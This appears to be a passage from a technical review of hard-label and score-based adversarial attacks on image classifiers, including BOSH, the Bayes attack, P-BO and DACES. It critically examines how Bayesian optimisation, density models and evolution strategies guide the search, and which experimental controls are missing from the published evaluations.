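High dimensions also weaken the broad prior that TPE relies on for exploration. With 26 good directions and 102 others, and the prior counted as one more point in each group, one draw in 27 comes from the prior. Far from every stored direction, only the prior contributes to l and g, so l/g is about 103/27, or 3.8. Near a good direction, the logarithm of l/g is in the hundreds if the bandwidth is 0.036 and the nearest bad direction is perpendicular. Because TPE picks the candidate with the highest l/g, it almost never picks one drawn from the prior. The attacker therefore has to set aside some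 samples for random directions, as BOHB does.

Software built for tuning can also fail here if it sets a minimum density. Syne Tune's code raises any density below 10⁻³² to that value to avoid dividing by zero. With 784 coordinates and a bandwidth of 0.3, even a typical draw from l has a density of around 10⁻⁷³. Both densities then equal the minimum, so every candidate gets a ratio of 1 and the selection step has no effect.

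### When a few search paths dominate

BOSH stores every intermediate step of the base attack along with its boundary distance, so a direction that survives many cuts contributes many points to the model. In the 32-direction schedule, if the attacker stores one point for every 200 queries, there are 128 points after four rounds, 26 of them in the best group. The two leading directions have 15 points each and could fill all 26 places, because distances fall along each path.

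The density l would then appear well supported but describe only two regions. GuidedRay's experiments with low-diversity sets showed that such near-copies can be of little use. Early steps of the leading paths would also fall into the worse group, just behind the later steps. The ratio l/g would then favour noise that continues along the path, a direction the base attack already follows using much better information.

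Storing intermediate steps also changes what the model predicts. TPE can connect a hyperparameter setting with its eventual result because the setting stays fixed while its loss improves, but a search direction moves as the base attack refines it. A model fitted to these intermediate points predicts where the boundary is close now, while an attacker choosing a new start needs to know where it will be close after refinement. For example, the slow starter from the halving example would leave one point at a distance of 2.37 before elimination. That point would go into the worse group and steer later draws away from a direction that would have ended at 0.82.

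Falkner and colleagues avoid mixing short and long runs by keeping the results for each budget separate and using those from the largest budget with enough data. An attacker could similarly store each starting direction once, with the latest distance reached from it. In the example, this would leave 32 points and a best group of seven, all from different starts, but some distances would still come from much shorter runs than others.

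## Gaussian processes and evolving Gaussian distributions

TPE estimates where good directions are common, whereas a Gaussian process models the objective itself, giving each new direction a predicted boundary distance and an uncertainty. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, keeps a single Gaussian distribution over candidates and moves it towards the best ones in each batch, without predicting their values.

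### Modelling the objective

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any set of points as jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two points are related: strongly for close neighbours and hardly at all for distant points. After T observations with values y, and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction at a new point x is normal with mean and variance

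μ(x) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**.

Here **k** is the vector of kernel values between x and the T observed points, and K is the T × T matrix of kernel values among them. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values, and the variance is smaller near the observed points.

Take the toy classifier with the added wall, and suppose the attacker has measured two directions: straight up (0.60) and 30 degrees above straight left (0.40). Let the prior mean be 0.50, the prior standard deviation 0.10, and let the kernel fall off as a bell curve with a length scale of 30 degrees. The predictions are:

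| Direction | μ | σ | μ − σ | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° above straight left (measured) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5° above straight left | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 60° above straight left | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Straight right | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

An acquisition function turns each prediction into a score for choosing the next query. Two examples are expected improvement and the confidence bound μ − βσ, which the attacker minimises. A larger β favours uncertain directions more strongly. With β = 1, the attacker next measures the direction 5 degrees above straight left, which is almost the best direction. The third row shows how the model can fail. The wall and the circle meet in a corner near 60 degrees, and a model whose kernel assumes smooth change places the boundary there more than three standard deviations too close.

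Inverting K takes time proportional to T³, where T is the number of observations. Xiao and colleagues give this cubic growth as their reason for using TPE in BOSH, and conclude that TPE is better suited to high-dimensional problems. But the dimension of the input only affects the time needed to compute the kernel values, which grows linearly with dimension. T would not have been very large in their case either. The MNIST run with halving alone used 161,183 queries per image, which is about 800 steps of Sign-OPT. Fitting a Gaussian process to 800 points takes a few hundred million arithmetic operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Fitting would be impractical only if every query counted as an observation, since K would then have 26 billion entries.

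### The Bayes attack

Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, count every query as an observation and limit the attack to 1,000 queries per image. Their Bayes attack fixes a size limit ε and looks for any perturbation δ within that limit that changes the prediction, rather than measuring boundary distances. The objective is 0 if the model misclassifies x + δ, and −1 otherwise.

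The attack searches over a small grid of numbers instead of the full image. For an ImageNet picture the grid has up to 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 entries, compared with 150,528 pixel values. Each attack runs as follows:

1. Draw five random grids, query the model on each, and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Find the grid with the highest expected improvement and shrink or clip it to the size limit.
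3. Map the grid to a full-size perturbation, add it to the image and query the model.
4. Stop if the prediction is wrong. Otherwise add the result to the data, refit and return to step 2.

The mapping depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, each grid entry becomes a block of equal pixel changes, so the largest change stays the same. For ℓ2 attacks, the entries are the strengths of low-frequency waves, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into pixel changes without altering the Euclidean length.

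With ℓ∞ limits of 0.05 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, the untargeted success rates within 1,000 queries were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Sign-OPT | 10.3% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| Bayes attack | 67.5% | 44.3% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 90.4% |

Targeted attacks were harder. The Bayes attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 (at a looser limit of 0.1) and 26.2% of the time on MNIST, while Sign-OPT stayed below 4% on both. In the untargeted setting, Sign-OPT needed five times the budget to match the Bayes attack on CIFAR-10, and it still fell short on MNIST with fifty times the budget.

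The comparison includes OPT and Sign-OPT, which are weak baselines here, but leaves out RayS, which was designed for this norm. In the ADBA experiments, RayS succeeded on about 80% of ImageNet images at the same perturbation limit and query budget. This makes a large advantage for the Bayes attack unlikely, though it doesn't show that RayS is better, because the models and images differ.

### What the Gaussian process contributes

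Until the first success, every observation is −1. If the fitted prior mean is also −1, the predicted value is −1 everywhere, and expected improvement reduces to σ(x)/√(2π), or about 0.4σ(x). The attack then picks the point where the model is least certain, which is the point least related to earlier queries. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the values are identical in the initial phase, but argue that the uncertainty still keeps the search from querying near old points. However, the attack stops at its first success, so the initial phase is the whole search, and the Gaussian process spreads the queries out without providing any information about where the boundary is.

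Spreading queries out can help a lot, as GuidedRay's low-diversity sets showed, but independent random draws in several hundred dimensions are already far apart. Shukla and colleagues found that other acquisition functions worked equally well, as we would expect if the choice of point mattered little.

The random draws may explain more of the success. For ℓ∞ attacks, the starting grids hold standard normal values, which Shukla and colleagues chose because most of them would be close to zero. But a standard normal value exceeds 0.05 in absolute value 96% of the time. If the attack clips the starting grids as it clips later ones, nearly every block moves up or down by the full limit of 0.05. The starting grids then produce random block patterns of the kind RayS searches, and many models are fragile to them. The successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 46 queries on average, so at most 9% of them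 needed more than 500.

One ablation separates the search from the subspace, by running Sign-OPT on the same low-frequency waves. The success rates for an ℓ2 limit of 20 were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 43.5% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Sign-OPT on low frequencies | 56.0% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| Bayes attack | 66.7% | 39.9% | 72.0% |

The subspace accounts for more than half the gain on all three networks and nearly all of it on VGG-16. None of the ablations replaces the Gaussian process with random draws from the same subspace, a test that would show whether the Gaussian process helps.

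### What a search subspace excludes

An 18 by 18 grid on a 224 by 224 image has blocks about 12 pixels wide, so the ℓ∞ attack can't vary the perturbation within a block. The low-frequency grid also excludes fine patterns. Even if no perturbation in the subspace succeeds, a smaller one outside it may.

If the decision boundary is flat, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation within the subspace is 1/√s times as long as the shortest one overall, where s is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. A random subspace of 972 dimensions captures 0.65% of the squared length on average, which makes the perturbation about 12 times as long as necessary. If a subspace captured 25%, the perturbation would be only twice as long as necessary.

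Searching low frequencies finds adversarial perturbations much more often than searching a random subspace. At the ℓ2 limit of 20 on ResNet-50, the Bayes attack succeeded on 66.7% of images with low-frequency waves and 33.3% with random vectors. The best mapping depends on the norm. Success rates were 67.5% with blocks and 59.2% with waves for ℓ∞, compared with 59.5% and 66.7% for ℓ2.

Another way to reduce the dimension is to use an additive model, which keeps every coordinate but assumes that the objective is a sum f₁ + f₂ + … of terms that each depend on a small group of coordinates. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) describes the score-based BayesOpt attack this way, with a local model for each low-dimensional part of the input. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models* (2020), a version that arranges the groups in a tree matched the success rate of an earlier additive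 attack on MNIST in 196 dimensions, with much less computation. Additive models don't rule out any perturbation, but they can miss one that works only when pixels in different groups change together.

### Using a surrogate's loss as the mean

A Gaussian process usually starts from a constant mean. An attacker with a surrogate model can do better, because classifiers trained for the same task often fail on similar inputs. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, use the surrogate's loss f′ as the prior mean in their attack, P-BO. The attack is score-based and maximises the target model's loss f within an ℓ∞ limit. The variance stays as before, and the predicted loss becomes

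μ(x) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹(y − y′) + f′(x),

where y′ holds the surrogate's losses at the points already queried. The Gaussian process therefore models only the difference between the two losses. If the models were identical, the prediction would be exact before the first query. Prior-OPT uses the surrogate's gradient at the current point, while P-BO uses its loss everywhere within the limit.

Cheng, Miao and colleagues bound the regret R_T, the sum over T queries of how far each one's loss falls short of the maximum. If the attacker picks each query by the confidence bound μ + βσ with β = ‖f − f′‖ₖ, then

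R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ₖ · √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + s⁻²)).

The norm ‖·‖ₖ is large for functions that change quickly compared with the kernel, and s² is the noise variance that the model assumes. The term γ_T is the largest value of ½ log det(I + s⁻²K) for any T points, and measures how much T observations can reveal about the function. The smallest shortfall so far is at most R_T/T. With a zero mean, the bound contains ‖f‖ₖ instead of ‖f − f′‖ₖ. The surrogate therefore improves the bound only if the difference between the two losses has a smaller norm than the target's loss. Because this condition can fail, P-BO gives the surrogate an adjustable weight.

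High dimensions can also keep the bound from improving with more queries. Suppose the search space has room for T points that the kernel treats as unrelated. Then K is the identity matrix, γ_T is (T/2) · log(1 + s⁻²), and the bound on the average shortfall is 2‖f − f′‖ₖ however large T becomes, because querying one point reveals nothing about the others.

On CIFAR-10, P-BO succeeded on 100% of images for all three target networks, with an average of 14 to 19 queries. Without the surrogate, the same search succeeded on at least 99.6% of images but averaged 81 to 93 queries. P-BO's median was 11 queries and its first ten are random, so at least half of the successful attacks ended by the first query selected using the Gaussian process. That query depends mostly on the surrogate's loss, so P-BO works here largely as a transfer attack followed by a few corrective queries.

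Surrogates were less useful on ImageNet. Against Inception-v3, P-BO raised the success rate from 89.2% to 91.4% and cut the average number of queries from 169 to 115. P-BO helped more against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where success rates rose from 20–26% to 27–36%. The surrogate there was also adversarially trained, so an attacker with only an ordinary surrogate can't expect the same gain.

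### CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each generation it draws λ candidates from a Gaussian distribution,

xᵢ ~ N(m, σ²C), for i = 1, …, λ,

where m is the mean, σ the step size and C the covariance matrix, which sets the shape of the cloud. It then ranks the candidates and moves the mean towards the better ones:

m ← m + c · Σ wᵢ(xᵢ:λ − m).

Here xᵢ:λ is the candidate with rank i and c is a learning rate. The weights are proportional to log((λ + 1)/2) − log i, and the sum includes only candidates with positive weights. With 23 candidates, it includes the best eleven. The best candidate gets 25% of the total weight, and the best six together get 85%. CMA-ES also updates C, stretching the distribution along directions in which good candidates lie.

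TPE can search several separate regions at once, but CMA-ES has a single centre and follows one region at a time. CMA-ES also uses only the ranking of the candidates, which suits a hard-label objective. An attacker can give a failed perturbation an arbitrarily large penalty without distorting the search, while a Gaussian process would have to fit the resulting jump in the objective.

The size of the covariance matrix is a problem in high dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, the full matrix would have 150,528² entries, or about 23 billion. A diagonal matrix has only 150,528, but it treats the pixels as independent. This restriction seems to do little harm once a subspace has reduced the dimension. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) compares both versions in score-based attacks on Inception-v3. On its finer grid of tiles, the full matrix succeeded on 99.2%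 of images and the diagonal one on 98.7%, with almost the same average number of queries. Without a subspace, the method can fail. *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports that CMA-ES alone did not reach a satisfactory adversarial picture when searching over more than 30,000 values.

### DACES

Earlier hard-label attacks used only (1+1)-CMA-ES, which compares one parent with one offspring. DACES, the attack in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026), uses a full population of 23. Its covariance is diagonal, and the better of its two versions searches a grid of 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 values and enlarges it in blocks to the size of the full image. DACES minimises the perturbation's ℓ2 length, plus a very large penalty if the model still predicts the correct class.

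If every candidate fails, this score cannot guide the search, because all candidates receive the same penalty and the shortest perturbation ranks first. DACES therefore starts by widening the search, keeping the mean at the original image and multiplying the step size by about 1.5 in each generation until candidates cross the boundary. Duwe and colleagues write that one misclassified candidate is enough to end this phase, but their pseudocode continues while at least 95% of candidates are correctly classified. With 23 candidates, one misclassification leaves 95.7% correctly classified, so under the pseudocode the phase ends only when at least two are misclassified.

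On ResNet-50, the first misclassified candidate always appeared within three generations, but it was far from the original image. At the initial step size of 0.085, a block pattern over 150,528 pixel values has an L2 norm of about 33, ignoring clipping, and the search ends at around 1.25. Without the widening phase, the attack failed completely on up to three of 200 images.

The second addition saves queries. Computing a perturbation's length is free, and only the check for misclassification costs a query, so DACES checks more candidates as the population nears the boundary:

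| Stage | Candidates checked | Ends when | Share of generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the one closest to the original | the model classifies it correctly | 0.6% |
| 2 | the effective population, about six | at least 75% of these are classified correctly | 61.6% |
| 3 | all | the share falls below 75% again | 37.8% |

DACES treats unchecked candidates as successful. Suppose that in stage 2 the model classifies four of the six nearest candidates correctly, so these four fail. The other two take the first two ranks, the four failures drop to the bottom, and unchecked candidates fill ranks 3 to 11, with 57% of the total weight. Some of these unchecked candidates may also be failures, although they are more likely to succeed because they lie further out. The risk seems worth taking because, in the other version of DACES, the rule allowed 2,575 generations on 30,000 queries instead of 1,428,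 and checking every candidate gave larger perturbations at nearly every budget.

Duwe and colleagues attacked 200 images on each of seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained. Averaging the median ℓ2 perturbations over the networks gives:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 | 25.0 |
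| CGBA | 19.67 | 7.38 | 3.77 | 75.2 |
| Triangle Attack | 8.91 | 6.12 | 5.46 | 126.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 | no GPU version |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 | 300.5 |

CGBA searches along semicircles between the image and a boundary point, and Triangle Attack adjusts the angles of a triangle formed by the image and two successive adversarial points. Triangle Attack is clearly the best at 1,000 queries but hardly improves after that. (1+1)-CMA-ES nearly matches DACES by 30,000 queries but takes twelve times as long, because it generates one candidate image at a time while DACES can classify a batch on the GPU. On a CPU, DACES took 4,332 seconds per image and HopSkipJump took 4,743.

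Results differ widely between networks, which the averages do not show. After 30,000 queries, DACES reached 1.25 on ResNet-50 and CGBA 4.36. But CGBA reached 0.70 on VGG-16 and 1.10 on the transformer ViT, where DACES reached 1.45 and 2.25 respectively. Duwe and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the curvature of the decision boundary, on which CGBA depends, but their plots of the loss around individual images showed no consistent pattern.

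DACES also benefited from automatic tuning on the four standard networks, while the other attacks ran with their published settings. Tuning mattered mainly below 10,000 queries. Overfitting to the 200 images doesn't seem to be a problem, because results on 800 more images were practically the same for four of the networks.

On CIFAR-100, CGBA and HopSkipJump both did better on average than DACES by the paper's main measure, which accumulates distortion over the whole run. This contradicts the abstract, which claims that DACES had the best average performance there too. DACES also lost its speed advantage on this dataset, taking 23.6 seconds against 23.8 for CGBA. CIFAR-100 images are small enough that DACES searched all 3,072 pixel values directly.

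### Does Bayesian optimisation fail in high dimensions?

Bayesian optimisation chooses queries using a probabilistic model of the objective. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues wrote that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the dimension, so that it can't be applied directly to adversarial examples. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), which presents a score-based forerunner of the Bayes attack, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues called Bayesian optimisation "practically infeasible" for ImageNet inputs with 268,203 values.

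The number of points needed to cover the space can grow exponentially with the dimension, but the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process to a given set of points does not. Whether the search has to cover the space depends on the kernel. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) points out that the distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the dimension. If the length scale stays fixed, the model soon treats all points as unrelated, and the regret bound becomes useless. The paper proposes a prior that makes length scales grow with the square root of the dimension too.

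For points at a typical distance, the kernel values show how much this matters:

| Kernel | 2 dimensions, length scale 0.5 | 784 dimensions, length scale 0.5 | 784 dimensions, length scale 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (bell curve) | 0.51 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ | 0.51 |
| Matérn-5/2 | 0.44 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.44 |

The Matérn kernel falls off more slowly at long distances than the squared exponential kernel. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tested both kernels on eleven benchmarks. Standard Bayesian optimisation often did badly with the squared exponential kernel, but with Matérn kernels it was consistently among the best methods and often outperformed methods designed for high dimensions.

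Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many of the failures to the fitting step. Software usually adjusts the length scale by following the gradient of the likelihood. If the initial length scale is so short that all the kernel values are near zero, that gradient vanishes and the length scale stays where it started. They also find that methods that search locally do better.

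The explanation is still open. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that a modified linear kernel, which assumes the objective is a tilted plane, rivals the most sophisticated methods. For an attacker this would be only a modest success, because fitting a plane amounts to estimating one gradient, which base attacks already do.

The 2019 claim is therefore too strong, but the new results don't necessarily extend to images. *BO-Arena* (2026) reports successes on problems with more than 1,000 dimensions. That covers the 972-dimensional grid of the Bayes attack, but an ImageNet picture has roughly 100 times as many dimensions.

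Cheng, Miao and colleagues tested a score-based attack that used a standard Gaussian process with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and no surrogate, with and without a subspace. Without the subspace, it succeeded on 89.2% of images against Inception-v3 within 1,000 queries. SignHunter, the best attack in the comparison that used neither a Gaussian process nor a subspace, reached 80.3%. So the search that looked infeasible in 2019 worked in this test, although a subspace raised the success rate to 94.1% and cut the average number of queries from 169 to 104.

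Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, compared global and local Bayesian optimisation in attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their own method, GRAPE, is local. A Gaussian process over a function also gives a normal distribution for its slope in any direction, and an earlier local method steps in the direction in which the function is most likely to decrease. Suwandi and Yin object that this ignores the size of the decrease. For example, slopes of −2 ± 1 and −0.2 ± 0.1 (mean ± standard deviation) are both 97.7% likely to be negative, but the expected decreases, if the slopes are negative, are about 2.1 and 0.21. GRAPE maximises this expected decrease. They report an average speedup of 5.4 times over the other methods.

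The same criterion would give 7.6 to a slope of 1 ± 10, which is more likely to go up than down. GRAPE therefore uses queries to reduce uncertainty about the gradient before each step. Its advantage supports the view that local search, rather than a model of the whole space, works in high dimensions.

GRAPE assumes a continuous objective, so it doesn't apply directly to one that is always 0 or −1. The boundary distance g would fit much better, because it is usually smooth. Each measurement of g takes tens of queries, but 25,000 queries would still give roughly a thousand observations, few enough that computation time cubic in their number wouldn't matter. Nobody appears to have published a hard-label attack that models g with a Gaussian process and length scales suited to the dimension.

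## Does resampling improve on the starting directions?

Density models, Gaussian processes and evolution strategies all propose new places to search, but searches from those places may not end closer to the original input than searches from the starting directions. Most of the hard-label evidence on this comes from Xiao and colleagues' experiments with BOSH.

### The BOSH loop

BOSH repeats a cycle of refinement, elimination and resampling:

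1. Draw a pool of random starting directions.
2. Run the base attack on each direction for one cutting interval, storing every intermediate direction with its boundary distance.
3. Rank the pool by current distance and discard the worse half.
4. Fit TPE to the stored directions and draw new ones from it.
5. Lengthen the interval (by a factor of 1.4 on MNIST) and return to step 2.

After a new direction joins the pool, the base attack refines it and the next cut can remove it, just like any other direction.

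The pseudocode does not make clear how many new directions step 4 adds. If it replaces every discarded direction, a pool of 30 stays at 30. If it adds fewer, the pool shrinks and later rounds concentrate on a few directions, as in plain halving.

The reported query totals aren't enough to determine how often BOSH resamples, so anyone reproducing it would have to guess. With the published cutting intervals for MNIST, a pool that stayed at 30 directions would use 30 × 3,500 + 30 × 4,900 = 252,000 queries in two rounds, about what Xiao and colleagues report for 30 starts. The same sum for pools of 50 and 100 also comes within 3% of their figures. But such a search would resample only once, and no direction would get more than 8,400 queries, so the published cap of 40,000 per direction would serve no purpose. A shrinking pool in which some searches stop early could produce similar totals over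 more rounds.

### Results on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues ran BOSH on 100 MNIST images with three pool sizes and the same size limit of 1.0 as in the restart experiment:

| Starts | BOSH success | BOSH queries per image | Success of plain restarts | BOSH queries as a share of restart queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | about 252,000 | 57% | 33% |
| 50 | 71% | about 410,000 | 63% | 32% |
| 100 | 71% | about 830,000 | 65% | 32% |

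For the same number of starts, BOSH broke six to ten more images than restarts and used a third as many queries. But BOSH also tried more directions, because a run that starts with 30 tests additional ones when it resamples.

According to the abstract, BOSH needs fewer queries than random restarts "by a factor of 10". This figure is for equal distortion. BOSH reached an average perturbation of 0.91 with 30 starts, while random restarts needed 100 starts and 2.57 million queries to match it. The saving depends on the target because the last restarts gain very little, and half as many queries had already brought the average down to 0.94. For a target of 0.94, the data show only that BOSH saves at least a factor of five, and for 0.98, which 30 restarts reached, at least a factor of three.

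BOSH also does better when query counts are nearly equal. Thirty restarts used 771,283 queries per image and broke 57 images, while BOSH with 100 starts used about 830,000 and broke 71. BOSH had already broken 71 with half as many queries, so it too had stopped improving.

Sign-OPT's success rate from a single start is 49% in one of the paper's tables and 51% in another, so it means little that BOSH broke 67 images and a hundred restarts broke 65. A lead of ten images is stronger evidence, but its significance depends on how many images each method broke that the other missed, which the success rates don't show. For example, if BOSH broke 15 images that the restarts missed and the restarts broke five that BOSH missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

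These comparisons test BOSH as a whole. The natural baseline for isolating the effect of resampling is halving alone, which broke 55 images from 30 starts. Adding resampling broke twelve more images and used about 91,000 more queries for each image attacked.

The results suggest that resampling directions helps in a way that extra random starts do not, though the evidence is weak. At the halving run's average number of queries per start, 252,000 queries would cover about 47 random starts. Halving can hardly break more images than running all of its starts to completion, and 50 completed starts broke 63 images, while BOSH broke 67 with those 252,000 queries. With 410,000 queries, halving could cover about 76 starts, but even 100 completed starts broke only 65 images, while BOSH broke 71. So even a halving schedule that never discarded the best direction would probably have broken four to six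 fewer images than BOSH. Differences this small could be due to chance, since four changed images would all change in the same direction one time in eight by chance alone.

### Inherited refinement

Xiao and colleagues also argue that resampling helps because it produces the best final direction "often", according to one passage, or "mostly", according to another, but they give no counts. Even with counts, this would be poor evidence that resampling helps, because the new directions start near directions that the base attack has already refined.

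The toy classifier with the added wall shows the problem. Suppose a search starts 58 degrees above straight left, where the boundary is 0.66 away, and moves down to 10 degrees, where it is 0.36 away. The attacker then draws a new direction nearby, at 30 degrees, where the distance is 0.40. The base attack refines this direction to straight left, where the distance is 0.35, the shortest found. Resampling produced this best direction, but the first search was already closer to the same minimum than the new direction was, and it had made most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.35.

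Resampled directions would win most of the time even if resampling contributed nothing. Imagine that each cut removes half the pool and the attacker replaces the discarded directions with exact copies of survivors, which then do neither better nor worse than the originals. After each cut, half the pool consists of copies, so the chance that the winner's path contains no copying halves every time:

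| Rounds of resampling | Winners with a copy in their path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |

If only half of the discarded directions are replaced, a third of the pool is new after each cut, and directions added since the start still make up 80% of the pool after four rounds. "Often" and "mostly" would therefore both be accurate even if the method only copied existing directions.

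How much of the earlier progress a new direction keeps depends on the noise in the draw. A direction drawn a few degrees from a refined one keeps nearly all of it, while one drawn 45 degrees away loses much of it. A win from that far away would be better evidence that the search had found a new basin. Counts of winning directions would be more informative if reported with the angle between each winner and the direction it was drawn from.

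A more direct test would continue the old direction with the same number of queries that its offspring received and compare their final distances. If the distances are usually the same, the resampling was redundant, but if the offspring's is often clearly shorter, resampling produced an improvement that more refinement would have missed. Because Sign-OPT's comparisons are random, two runs from the same point can also diverge, so the test should include a second continuation of the old direction.

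An attacker who wants a short perturbation has no reason to care whether the progress came from the old search or the new direction. The distinction matters for explaining BOSH, because TPE is only one of many ways to place a new direction near a good one.

### The missing controls

To find out what the density model contributes, an experimenter would change step 4 of the loop and leave everything else alone, including the images, the starting directions, the cutting schedule and the total number of queries. Four versions would be enough:

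| What fills the place of a discarded direction | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the saved queries spent on more starts | The baseline |
| A fresh random direction | Compared with the baseline, the value of adding starts late |
| A survivor plus random noise | Compared with fresh directions, the value of inherited refinement |
| A draw from the density model | Compared with noise, the value of the model |

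The noise should turn a survivor by about the same angle as the model's draws do. Otherwise the experiment would compare two noise levels.

A fresh random direction might also be eliminated only because it started late. On MNIST, a direction added after the first cut gets 4,900 queries before the second, while the original directions have had 8,400. A fair comparison would first give each new direction the 3,500 queries it missed and count them against the budget.

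The most important of these controls is adding random noise to survivors. The success rates for restarts already make it unlikely that fresh random directions would match BOSH on MNIST, but nothing in the paper rules out that noisy survivors would. In 784 dimensions, choosing among a hundred candidates by their density ratio barely changes the direction of the noise, so the model could help mainly by choosing which survivor to perturb. The experiment would also take little compute, since each version would need about 25 million queries to a small network (252,000 for each of 100 images). No later study appears to have run it.

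The nearest evidence comes from a white-box attack on trees. After its greedy search has converged, the attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* tries to escape the local minimum with plain noise. It moves each coordinate to a nearby random value with probability 0.1, which on MNIST changes about 78 of the 784 pixels, and resumes the search if one of 300 such trials gives a smaller perturbation. The paper reports average ℓ2 perturbations with this step on and off:

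| Dataset | Noise off | Noise on | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Random noise with no statistical model closed about half the gap to the true minimum on both datasets. It also roughly doubled the running time (from 0.105 to 0.243 seconds per image on MNIST), and the paper doesn't report how much extra starts would have achieved in the same time. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a hard-label attacker, who would need at least 300 queries for 300 trials. But it shows that adding noise to a converged solution can be a strong competitor, and a density model would have to beat it to justify the added complexity.

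### Gains with ten times the queries

Xiao and colleagues report that BOSH also did better than plain Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For gradient-boosted trees, it raised the success rate from 52% to 81% on HIGGS and from 49% to 79% on MNIST. Wrapping BOSH around the white-box C&W attack raised that attack's success rate on the MNIST network from 60% to 67%. BOSH also improved results against a network protected by a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

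In each of these comparisons, the baseline runs the base attack once, while BOSH runs it on a pool. Where the paper gives query counts, BOSH uses about ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, it used 142,738 queries per image and Sign-OPT used 15,285. On MNIST, the figures were about 252,000 and 25,456. A robustness tester who switched from Sign-OPT to BOSH would see the whole gain, but some of it would have come from any sensible use of the extra queries.

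On the MNIST network, BOSH raised the success rate from 49% to 67%, a gain of 18 images. Its query budget would have allowed about ten restarts, and even thirty restarts succeeded on only eight more images than one restart did. Extra queries spent on restarts would therefore account for at most eight of the 18 images, and the design of BOSH for at least ten.

No such estimate is possible for the trees, where the effect of the method is probably hardest to separate from that of the budget. If Sign-OPT's final distances in the 400-start experiment were spread evenly over their range, a single run on the boosted trees would average 1.0 and the best of ten would average 0.59. On the network, the improvement would be only from 1.46 to 1.38. Ten plain restarts could therefore produce a large gain on trees and a small one on networks. The gains of 29 and 30 points on trees, which look like the best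 results in the paper, therefore don't show that resampling works better on trees.

The results also don't show how close BOSH comes to the smallest perturbation. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Sign-OPT's average perturbation on MNIST trees was many times the exact minimum. An attack can succeed on many more images within a fixed perturbation limit and still be far above that minimum. The models differ, so the two sets of results can't be combined. Integer programming on the trees that BOSH attacked would have answered the question.

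C&W's end points from 400 starts on one image lay within 0.06 of each other, which suggests that restarts alone would add little, although end points may vary much more on other images. Yet BOSH broke seven more images when added to C&W. This brought C&W only to the same 67% that BOSH reached with Sign-OPT, despite C&W's white-box access. The obvious comparison would be to run C&W ten times per image and keep the best result.

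### Redrawing whole populations

Evolutionary attacks resample in every generation, so their results are relevant to this question, but none isolates the effect of resampling from a model. Duwe and colleagues' DACES comes closest in the hard-label setting, because it redraws its whole population each generation. The older (1+1)-CMA-ES has one parent and one offspring, so it is much like adding noise to a single survivor.

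DACES was clearly better on average on ImageNet, but the results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. Duwe and colleagues score each attack by multiplying the perturbation size by the query count at each step and adding up the products, so lower scores are better:

| CIFAR-100 network | DACES | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21,241 | 17,672 |
| ResNet-34 | 20,484 | 17,950 |
| VGG-16 | 20,212 | 19,719 |
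| ViT | 101,338 | 307,931 |

The attack that adds noise to a single parent did better on three of the four networks, by 2% to 17%. DACES had the better average only because of ViT, where its score was a third of the other attack's. The two attacks also differ in how they start, how they use queries and how much tuning they received, so the results can't be attributed to the population alone. Still, redrawing a whole population from a fitted distribution is evidently not always better than perturbing one good solution.

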